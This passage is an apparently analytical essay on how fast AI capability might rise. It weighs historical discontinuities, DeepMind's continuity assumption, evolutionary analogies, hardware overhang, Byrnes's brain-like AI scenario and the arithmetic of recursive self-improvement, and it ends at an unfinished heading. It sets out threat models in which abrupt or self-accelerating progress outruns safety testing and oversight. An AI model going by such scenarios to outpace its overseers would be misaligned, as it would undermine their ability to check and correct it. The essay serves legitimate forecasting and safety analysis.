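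| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Four of the ten cases are ways of getting something across the Atlantic, so the ten aren't independent. They also aren't the ten most important inventions. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and the German army apparently built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Penicillin is missing because the researchers found no jump in American syphilis deaths or cases. The printing press is missing too, although soon after its invention book production began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

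### Why explosives and transatlantic travel jumped

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On these round numbers, explosive power had been doubling every 500 years, and the bomb added about 11 doublings at once, equal to some 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and estimates about 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the earlier trend give more than 3,000.

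AI Impacts thinks the more direct cause of this jump is that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, rather than the usual explanation, a chain reaction that requires a critical mass of material. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the jump from Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and a pile of uranium, which concerns how quickly one pile goes from inert to highly reactive. The jump in weapons came from the difference in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions, and would have occurred however slowly a pile heated up.

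Nobody had built a weaker nuclear bomb ten years earlier because hardly anybody knew that such a bomb was possible. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that even physicists generally doubted it until a few years before the first bomb was built. Once people took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national output. This is an exception to Christiano's argument about profitable precursors, which assumes that investors know what they could be building.

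The jump disappears if we measure cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no clear progress in 1945. However, the online post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths, even counting development costs.

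The jump in transatlantic travel had a different cause. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 48 km/h, a speed the best liners averaged by 1909, so even if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred metres, and the crossing required a range of about 2,600 kilometres. Aeroplanes therefore improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, roughly four times as fast as the record liner.

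Aeroplanes hadn't suddenly become faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Limited range had held aeroplanes back, and once they could fly far enough, all the speed they had gained over the years counted at once.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if its engines first bring it to about 13,000 km/h. By 1945, the fastest aeroplane crossing had averaged 533 km/h. Engineers also built slower rockets, but those would have fallen into the sea before reaching the other side. Grace notes that someone who watched rockets gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. The ability to send a missile across the Atlantic therefore arrived all at once, even though engineers had built plenty of weaker test models of the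 kind Vinding asks about.

### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe relies on such jumps being rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. The paper doesn't assume smooth growth over calendar time, because AI that automates research could make those inputs grow very quickly.

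Much of the plan depends on this assumption. If ability grows smoothly, developers can test their safeguards on current systems, extend the trend a little and prepare for the next ones. Shah and colleagues admit that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Their plan allows for occasional surprises in narrow abilities, provided that a model doesn't go straight from failing at a task to doing it reliably.

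Shah and colleagues give a general reason to expect smooth progress wherever people put a lot of effort into improving something. Researchers divide the work into many subproblems. If all of these must be solved, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can substitute for another, progress is the sum of many contributions, so lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. Like Christiano, they add that researchers use up the easy gains first. They then check this reasoning against AI Impacts' study and conclude that large jumps are rare. They also cite AI benchmarks, which are more direct evidence.

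They find threshold effects the most compelling argument for a future jump. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step improves its answers only once the model is large enough. They answer this argument in a similar way. Thresholds certainly exist in other fields, they say, but large jumps are still rare there, so they expect that crossing a threshold in AI will probably have little effect.

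AI Impacts' data give the general argument some support. The researchers distinguished features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its purpose, such as how much cotton a gin can process. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 of the 88 jumps of more than ten years. The six trends in product performance contained two, neither of them large. AI Impacts suggests that when people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements, and that there are plenty of small ones to find. Developers care about general ability in AI, so it should behave more like the performance trends, although six trends are a small sample.

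### How much the base rate can settle

Large jumps look much rarer when counted by time than by progress. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. But these jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend, and Grace treats that as the chance that any given level of performance was reached in one. The 14 percent figure suits AGI better, because the worry is about how AI crosses one particular level, however long it takes to get there. Both figures are probably too high because of how the researchers chose the trends. Even so, one in seven is well above zero, and Grace came away thinking that large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, "though still not that common".

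The counts also depend on what we measure and which curve we fit. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was centuries ahead of the trend for short messages, but a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warships of the period had been following. There is no settled scale for general AI ability, so two people could disagree about whether the same new model was a jump.

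DeepMind's argument about thresholds has a gap, because AI Impacts counted only jumps. We don't know how many thresholds inventors crossed without a jump, so we can't work out how often crossing one produces a jump. In at least two of the ten cases, the Atlantic flight and the missile, a threshold is the best explanation. In both, one ability improved for years but didn't count until another was good enough.

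AI could follow that pattern. If a system must get 100 steps right in a row to finish a job, and it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it finishes 0.6 percent of its jobs. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent of them, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. An improvement of about five points on single steps has turned a product that was useless to customers into a good one. Shah and colleagues concede that people often care most about measures like the share of jobs finished, and that it isn't clear whether anyone can predict these from smoother measures.

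Their point about luck cancelling out depends on how independent the contributions to progress are. If progress is the average of *n* equally variable contributions, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, its standard deviation is √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) times that of a single contribution. With 100 independent contributions, the standard deviation falls to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 71 percent, and adding thousands more contributions barely reduces it further. Shah and colleagues expect the contributions to be at least partly independent, which is reasonable while different teams work on different problems, but would be less so if one new training method improved nearly every skill at once.

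Even if large jumps are rare, how much to worry about them also depends on their consequences. Nuclear weapons were one of the 63 events in AI Impacts' data that produced a jump of more than ten years, and they shaped military planning for decades. DeepMind's safeguards would probably fail after a large enough jump in general ability, so even a few percent chance of such a jump would be a serious weakness in its plan.

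It is also debatable whether AI is comparable to ships, bridges and explosives. Thousands of people are working on AI with billions of dollars, which should make progress smoother than it was for a ship that one engineer wanted to be enormous. But AI can help design its successors, which ships and bridges can't do. Shah and colleagues aren't convinced by arguments that AI is fundamentally different, but they allow that a big enough change of method could create new subproblems and a new rate of progress, in which case the historical comparison might not apply. Explosives went through such a change in 1945 with the atomic bomb, which was far more powerful than a forecaster would have expected from the previous thousand years of data.

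## Could one missing idea turn a weak system into a powerful one?

The atomic bomb broke the old trend in explosives because physicists had learned something new about atoms. Some people expect a discovery about intelligence to do the same for AI. A human researcher could find the missing idea and add it to a mediocre system to get a very powerful one, so this doesn't require an AI that improves itself. People most often cite human evolution as evidence for this view.

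### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees shared ancestors several million years ago. Human brains have since become about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but natural selection had no time to redesign them from scratch. Yet humans run nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's written debate, Yudkowsky treats this as evidence about minds in general. Natural selection can't have added very many genes in that time. Yet a brain that had evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people was general enough to learn chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of our ancestors had practised. Yudkowsky concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce many abilities at once. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 percent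 of the human impact on the world.

If AI works the same way, a developer could make a modest change to a system and end up far ahead. A rival whose design is 95 percent the same might be as far behind as a chimpanzee is behind a human.

Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk compares species on an imaginary intelligence scale. He wants readers to see intelligence as a matter of degree, not something only humans have, and to see that levels well above ours are possible. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), his fullest reply to the comparison with chimpanzees, Vinding criticises a similar-looking scale.

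| | Gloor's scale | The scale Vinding criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 100 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 350 | 60 |
| "Village idiot" | 400 | 90 |
| Average human | 500 | 98 |
| Einstein | 750 | 100 |

On Gloor's scale, Einstein is 250 points above the average person, who is 150 points above a chimpanzee. On the other scale, those gaps are 2 points and 38 points, so an AI improving at a steady rate would pass through the whole human range almost at once. Vinding's main complaint is that the human range is much wider than that, which is a good objection to the narrow scale but not to Gloor's, where the range is already wide. On both scales, though, the step from a chimpanzee to the least able human is small compared with the difference in what they can do. The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to judge how hard that step would be for an engineer.

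Vinding uses chess as evidence that human ability spans a wide range. Computers could beat human novices in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times as much computing power. A beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Estimates put a perfect player at around 3,600. So the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfection.

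If other skills resemble chess, AI will take years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, and people will have time to notice. But chess may be a poor guide, as Vinding partly admits. Two perfect players would probably draw every game, so the rules limit how high a rating can go. There is no obvious limit of this kind on how good a machine could be at engineering or persuasion.

### What natural selection was selecting for

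Christiano accepts that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees abruptly, but he doesn't think AI will follow the same pattern. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Natural selection mostly favours whatever helps an individual have offspring, and an individual gains very little by passing knowledge to the next generation. Chimpanzees were therefore never under much pressure to become good at technology, science or teaching. There could have been simple changes that would have made them far better at all three but went unused for millions of years. Once selection began to reward these skills, progress was very fast.

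AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make useful systems. Christiano expects them to find simple improvements early, when the effects are still small.

Yudkowsky replies that this is a reason to expect AI to develop differently from human intelligence, but not a reason to expect it to develop smoothly. He agrees that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, and that the training of large language models follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. But he still thinks the human case shows that some small design changes have huge effects, and that AI researchers could find one before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

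Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims, both of which must be true for it to hold. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gives about a 50 percent chance. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple change that makes AI much more powerful, which he gives only 30 percent. If the claims were independent, the chance of both being true would be about 15 percent, though Ngo doesn't multiply them and says the questions are very hard to pin down. The exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

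Ngo is doubtful partly because of a threshold effect in culture. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. On average, the skill then reaches 1/(1 − *p*) learners, counting the one who finally gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. So a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture far more valuable, even if no gene for culture appeared. Ngo gives a 40 percent chance that other animals lack culture mainly because it wouldn't be very useful without better general and social skills. He gives a 45 percent chance that the main reason is that selection didn't directly reward cultural skills, which is the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, and a 15 percent chance that these skills are too complex for other animals to acquire.

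Ngo also doubts that AI researchers are as thorough as Christiano's argument requires. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Researchers today choose a training method and a goal, but they poorly understand the details that the training process works out. They may also be unable to specify the skills they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow. A developer in that position is a bit more like natural selection than Christiano assumes, because a large new ability can appear as a side effect.

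In Christiano's favour, Ngo points out that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. A program that writes good paragraphs but can't check its facts is useful to an editor, who can check them, while an ape that can plan a hunt but can't find water will die. AI's usefulness should therefore grow more smoothly than a species' success, even if the underlying abilities improve in jumps.

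### Brains or culture?

Vinding has a different objection, that better brains explain only part of the gap. Chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory. In his critique of Gloor, Vinding adds that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans. He thinks humans took over the world because they had a set of useful features, including language, nimble hands, upright walking and a strong tendency to learn from each other. If any one of these were missing, he says, humanity would be almost helpless.

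These features allowed people to build on what earlier generations had learned. Early humans could presumably have learned physics about as well as we can, but nobody was there to teach them. The gap in power opened mostly between early humans and modern ones, over thousands of years, as knowledge accumulated in many brains and later in books. Vinding calls the start of science and of cumulative technology "zero-to-one" steps and thinks nobody can repeat them. A machine may improve our physics, but it can't take us from no physics to some. He concludes that a better brain in a single machine would have far less effect than people expect from the comparison with chimpanzees.

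Vinding's account doesn't explain why only humans started accumulating knowledge. Chimpanzees live in groups, use tools and have had just as much time. Some biological change must have made the difference, even if its main effect was to make people better at learning from each other. So a fairly modest change had an enormous effect, but only after a long delay. AI may not face the same delay, since it can start with nearly everything people have written down. Once one copy of a program has learned a skill, its owner can also give that skill to all the other copies, which is impossible with human apprentices.

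If a better brain was the decisive step, Yudkowsky has to explain why people with roughly modern brains lived for most of their history without farming. He says that humans needed some further mental tools, which they could invent without any new genes, and that this was incredibly fast by evolutionary standards. It was, but tens of thousands of years is a long time by any other standard. He also needs a reason to think that the crucial small change still lies ahead for AI. If the key human advantage was the ability to absorb what other people know, language models already have a good deal of that ability, and AI may be partway through its equivalent of the transition from chimpanzee to human.

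Tomasik suspects that human evolution was a gradual takeoff, because no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. Each generation did differ only slightly from the last, but this didn't help other animals, because humans still ended up in control of every other large species. A human generation also lasts about 25 years, whereas AI companies often release a new model within months.

### Bostrom's missing insight and hidden progress

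Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes several ways AI could cross a threshold, none of which depend on human evolution. In one, programmers have every part of a human-level AI except a single key insight. They keep improving the other parts while they look for it, but the system as a whole remains poor, just as a Bugatti without a fuel pump won't run however good the rest of the car is. Once somebody has the insight, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it.

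Tomasik finds few precedents for a single idea making a weak system powerful, though he admits that nuclear weapons may be an exception. Even neural networks developed in stages, and he says that the most important advances in machine learning might halve the error rate, which is commercially valuable but far from an astronomical gain. In his experience, the data that a program learns from matters more than the choice of algorithm. He also doubts that general intelligence is like a car that won't run with one part missing. If an AI system lacks a part, engineers can usually use a cruder substitute or have a person do that part of the work, and the partial system would already be worth selling.

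In Bostrom's second case, an AI makes progress that nobody notices. The AI contains a collection of specialised programs and a general reasoner, and it always uses the better answer. The specialised programs start out far ahead and improve slowly. The general reasoner starts out poor, but its ability doubles every year (an illustrative rate).

| Year | Specialised programs | General reasoner | What users see |
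|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 54 | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 58 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 60 | 160 | 160 |

For three years, users see the system gain 2 points a year. Then it gains 24 points in one year and 80 in the next, even though each part is still improving at the same rate as before.

Tomasik thinks it is absurd that a system would improve unnoticed, because its developers would need to know its performance in detail. A developer who tested the general reasoner separately would see it double every year and could predict when it would overtake the rest. But this only protects people who can see those tests and take them seriously. In year 3, an outsider would still have no reason to expect anything unusual.

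### What happened when AI learned to read

In Bostrom's third case, an AI becomes able to understand what it reads, perhaps about as well as a ten-year-old. It can then read entire libraries at the speed of a computer and soon knows more than any human. Because the knowledge is already in the books, a small gain in reading ability produces a huge gain in what the system can do.

Tomasik replies that humanity as a whole wrote the internet and has already read most of it, so reading it wouldn't be enough to make an AI more capable than humanity. He also doubts that comprehension would appear suddenly. An AI that reads like a six-year-old should come before one that reads like a ten-year-old, and commercial pressure would lead owners to put each version to work on the internet as soon as it was at all useful.

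Language models have mostly developed in the order Tomasik expected. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 books in 2018, GPT-2 on text from some eight million web pages in 2019, and GPT-3 on a far larger collection in 2020. The company gave each model large amounts of text before it could understand any of it. The models learned by predicting the next word, so more text helped even those that understood it poorly. AI companies therefore used up the stock of written knowledge over several generations of models instead of all at once.

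Bostrom was still right on an important point, because reading gave a single system a working knowledge of law, medicine, programming and much else, without developers having to build a separate program for each subject. It also happened quickly. In an essay discussed below, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes counts only five years from 2018, before large language models existed, to GPT-4 in 2023. He argues that learning by imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it isn't clear how to get much beyond it. This is close to Tomasik's point that humanity had already read the internet. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so language models may no longer be limited to what they can learn by reading.

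### Hardware overhang

Finding a missing idea has a bigger effect if the hardware to exploit it already exists, a situation called a hardware overhang. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and the best available program needs 10,000 of them to do the work of one engineer. The company can run ten artificial engineers. Then somebody discovers a program that does the same work on 10 chips. The company can now run 10,000 artificial engineers on the chips it already owns.

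Gloor uses this idea to argue that a long period of slow progress could end abruptly. Hardware would keep improving during that period, so a better algorithm that arrived late would have much more computing power to work with. Ngo says this depends on whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power makes up for the years without new ideas and smooths out progress. If they are complements, more computing power increases the effect of each new idea, so a late idea causes a bigger jump.

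Some arithmetic shows when a delay matters. Suppose performance grows with the square root of computing power under the old method and in direct proportion to it under the new one.

| Computing power | Old method | New method | Gain from the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |

Here the idea is worth ten times as much if it comes late. But a method that doubled performance at every level of computing power would cause the same proportional jump whenever somebody found it. The extra danger of a late discovery therefore comes from methods that make better use of additional computing power, and such methods exist. Byrnes cites a 2020 study in which transformers, the networks behind modern language models, and an older type of network improved along different curves as computing power grew.

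Vinding is sceptical of Gloor's scenario for two reasons. First, he takes a long period of slow progress as some evidence that no major improvement is imminent. Second, he thinks that ideas in machine learning have usually come before the hardware needed to use them. Many of the methods behind recent progress are decades old and became practical only when computers were powerful enough. When ideas come first, people start using them as soon as computers can barely run them, so no overhang of unused computing power builds up.

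This argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now. AI companies have since filled enormous data centres with chips to train and run language models. If somebody discovers a much more efficient kind of AI, those chips will be available for it immediately.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes expects such a discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group with little hardware builds a superintelligence while the rest of the world carries on much as before. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. But he thinks language models will never get there, and that a different approach, modelled on how the brain learns, eventually will.

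Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such an approach exists. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Nobody knows how this algorithm works, but it has to be simple enough for its design to fit in the human genome. With that same design, unmodified, humans have invented farming, computers and rocket ships. Eight billion people have it, and one who wants to learn industrial design can do so. Byrnes says current AI is missing this "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

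He also expects brain-like AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that someone could train a human-level system from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, using about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A commenter on the essay roughly estimates that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, or 15 times as many. The commenter estimates that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Thousands of organisations could afford even the higher price.

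Byrnes's most distinctive claim is that by the time a new kind of AI is clearly relevant, its developers will have solved nearly all the hard problems. It won't attract much attention or money until it can do something that language models can't, and language models can already do a great deal. They got good quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming impressive.

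He therefore estimates that the remaining research would take somewhere between 0 and 30 person-years, the upper end being 15 people working for two years. He estimates that the *AI 2027* scenario needs millions of person-years to make the same progress. He expects the new approach to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that this could happen in a single training run lasting perhaps a couple of weeks.

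None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks self-improvement could happen, but only near the end of the process, where it would shorten an already short period. In his view, an AI that is excellent at AI research would already be excellent at everything else. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky's emphasis on self-improvement.

Byrnes's scenario works like Bostrom's example of hidden progress, but across a whole industry. In the table of the two-part system, language models take the place of the specialised programs, and brain-like AI takes the place of the general reasoner. The better language models become, the longer a rival approach goes unnoticed, and the more powerful it is when it overtakes them. Tomasik's reply only partly helps here, because although the few researchers who work on brain-like AI would know how well it was doing, most other people would have no reason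 to ask.

Byrnes also has an answer to Vinding's question about the slightly less competent test models. He thinks they would exist, but as small demonstrations in research papers, with few uses and little resemblance to a dangerous system.

### Why hasn't anybody found it already?

If a simple and enormously valuable idea were available, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology rarely appears suddenly, many years after people could have invented it. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea, but far less money had gone into looking for a better suitcase than has gone into AI research.

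His comparison with mathematics is more convincing. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that the proof might still be short and simple, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them. He also mentioned causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

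Language models might also find the idea before any human does. Byrnes expected them to remain useful tools, much like programming software, and never to become autonomous researchers. He says he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, because he worries about the world after the discovery, whoever makes it. But his being wrong would matter for the Bugatti objection, because a world in which AI systems do original research isn't a Stone Age. People there would have much better tools for noticing and studying a new kind of AI.

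Some commenters doubt that the brain holds a missing idea. One points out that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer that perform about as well but not substantially better. This could mean that they all face the same limit, and that most gains come from adding data and computing power. The commenter also quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another replies that a shared limit might just as well be a weakness of the whole family of methods, as Byrnes believes.

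### Would the new approach start out expensive?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes, in the comments on the essay. He expects a weaker version of any new approach to come first, and to run on a huge amount of hardware. Early versions of an algorithm are usually inefficient, and a company with a large data centre can make up for that by using more chips. So he expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would fit it into existing trends and make its arrival less abrupt.

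Byrnes answers that researchers will make the new algorithms efficient while still working with small demonstrations, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of work could shorten to weeks. This is plausible for the easy efficiency gains. But AI companies have shown that they will spend billions of dollars on a method that works but is inefficient, and only one of them would need to try a promising brain-like system at scale.

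Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies a short project either. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research. Another commenter argues that natural selection can only keep changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that each helped on their own. If there are 20 of them, a number the commenter admits to making up, the first few might produce an expensive or mediocre AGI, and the rest could still take a lot of work. At ten person-years each, the last 15 would take 150 person-years, five times Byrnes's upper limit.

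Another commenter uses the steam engine to point out a weakness in that argument. Engineers developed steam engines from simpler machines that worked at every stage. But somebody who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, people who copy the brain won't necessarily discover its parts in the order they evolved. Byrnes himself answers that a brain-like system with parts missing could exist for a long time without doing anything that language models couldn't do better.

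The two men also disagree about what AlphaZero's history shows. Byrnes says it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warns that comparing two moments in a single training run can make progress look faster than it is.

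He prefers to measure progress in standard deviations of skill among human players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5, a gap of 5.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing power, so crossing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where it matches top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times as much computing power. A company could manage a 30-fold increase fairly quickly by moving a small project into a large data centre, but a 38,000-fold increase would probably take years of improvements in chips and algorithms.

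Byrnes argues that people who expect smooth progress need some obstacle that would let a new approach become impressive but then keep it from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he says, they could turn to some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency as the obstacle. The first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match a top expert, and closing that gap would take time.

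In the same discussion, Byrnes asked what researchers had changed to make language models more efficient since 2019. Greenblatt replied that much of this was secret and that nobody understood it very well. Byrnes then looked into it himself and published his answer in February 2026. In a note added to the original essay in July 2026, he stands by his argument and says that the usual story, in which many small improvements add up to an enormous gain over many years, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks it reflects language models' heavy reliance on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

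This removes one reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't provide much evidence for the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. That estimate still rests mainly on Byrnes's view of how the cortex works, and there is no brain-like system to check it against. Gradual improvement in language models wouldn't settle the matter, because Byrnes expects a different approach to overtake them. However, language models could make his scenario irrelevant by reaching superintelligence first.

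Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance to the basement scenario, which he defines as a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips, or the equivalent, going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thinks a large jump somewhere in the industry is more likely, meaning a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective computing power. He puts the chance of such a jump at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate that possibility.

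## Could AI that improves AI turn gradual progress into an explosion?

Recursive self-improvement poses a different problem for the Bugatti objection than a missing idea, which would make one step unusually large. With self-improvement, every step could be as small as Vinding expects, but the time between steps could keep shrinking.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's fraction

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

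Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for design ability and designs one that scores 110. That one designs a machine that scores 115, the next reaches 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 120. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the general point that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something other than intelligence holds up the work. A larger gain in one generation also doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, as the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes.

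Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* leaves room for these doubts. He treats the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

Effort is the amount of skilled design work going into the system, and difficulty is how much of that work each further gain requires. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the AI supplies most of it, each improvement also increases the effort going into the next one. Progress then speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty, and slows down if difficulty grows faster.

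### The mathematics of an explosion

Let *I* stand for the intelligence of the best AI system, and d*I*/d*t* for how fast it is rising. If people do all the design work and their own intelligence stays the same, the simplest assumption is steady progress:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*

A system that starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year reaches 200 after ten years and 400 after thirty. If the AI does the design work instead, it is natural to suppose that a system twice as intelligent makes progress twice as fast:

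d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

With *k* = 0.1, the system also starts out gaining 10 points a year, but it reaches 272 after ten years and about 2,000 after thirty. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, and the system doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the equation holds. It isn't yet an intelligence explosion, because the doublings don't get faster. The equation also leaves out Bostrom's difficulty.

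To include it, let *A* be the level of AI software at a company whose stock of chips never changes. One way to measure *A* is by how many AI researchers the company can run on those chips, so that *A* doubles when new software lets it run twice as many, or gives it an equally useful gain in their ability. Two numbers then decide what happens. Each doubling of research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*a*, where *a* is the return to extra effort. Each doubling of *A* also makes further progress harder, by a factor of 2^*b*. Putting effort over difficulty, as Bostrom does, gives the percentage growth rate of the software:

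(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *k* × *A*^*a* / *A*^*b* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

If *a* − *b* is 0.5, each doubling of the software raises its growth rate by 41 percent, so the next doubling takes 71 percent as long. If *a* − *b* is −0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. The table shows how many years each doubling takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doubling | *a* − *b* = 0.5 | *a* − *b* = 0 | *a* − *b* = −0.5 |
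|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4th | 0.35 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 5th | 0.25 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10th | 0.04 | 1 | 22.6 |
| Total for ten | 3.3 | 10 | 75 |

However many doublings we add to the first column, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.707), or about 3.4 years. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely good software by then. Real growth has to flatten out at some point, because any task requires some minimum amount of computation and a chip can perform only so many operations a second. But if it flattened out after ten doublings, the software would still have become 1,024 times as good in 3.3 years, and the last doubling would have taken 16 days.

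The answer to Vinding is that self-improvement could shorten the time available to test each version. Suppose the company finishes a new version whenever its software has improved by 10 percent, or about seven times per doubling. In the first year, a new version appears roughly every seven weeks. During the tenth doubling, one appears about every two days. Each version is only slightly better than the last, so all the "slightly less competent" test models that Vinding asks about exist. But a safety team that needed a month to examine one of the late versions would finish about a dozen versions behind. Even Tomasik, who expects a gradual takeoff, thinks people would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking.

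### Forethought's estimates

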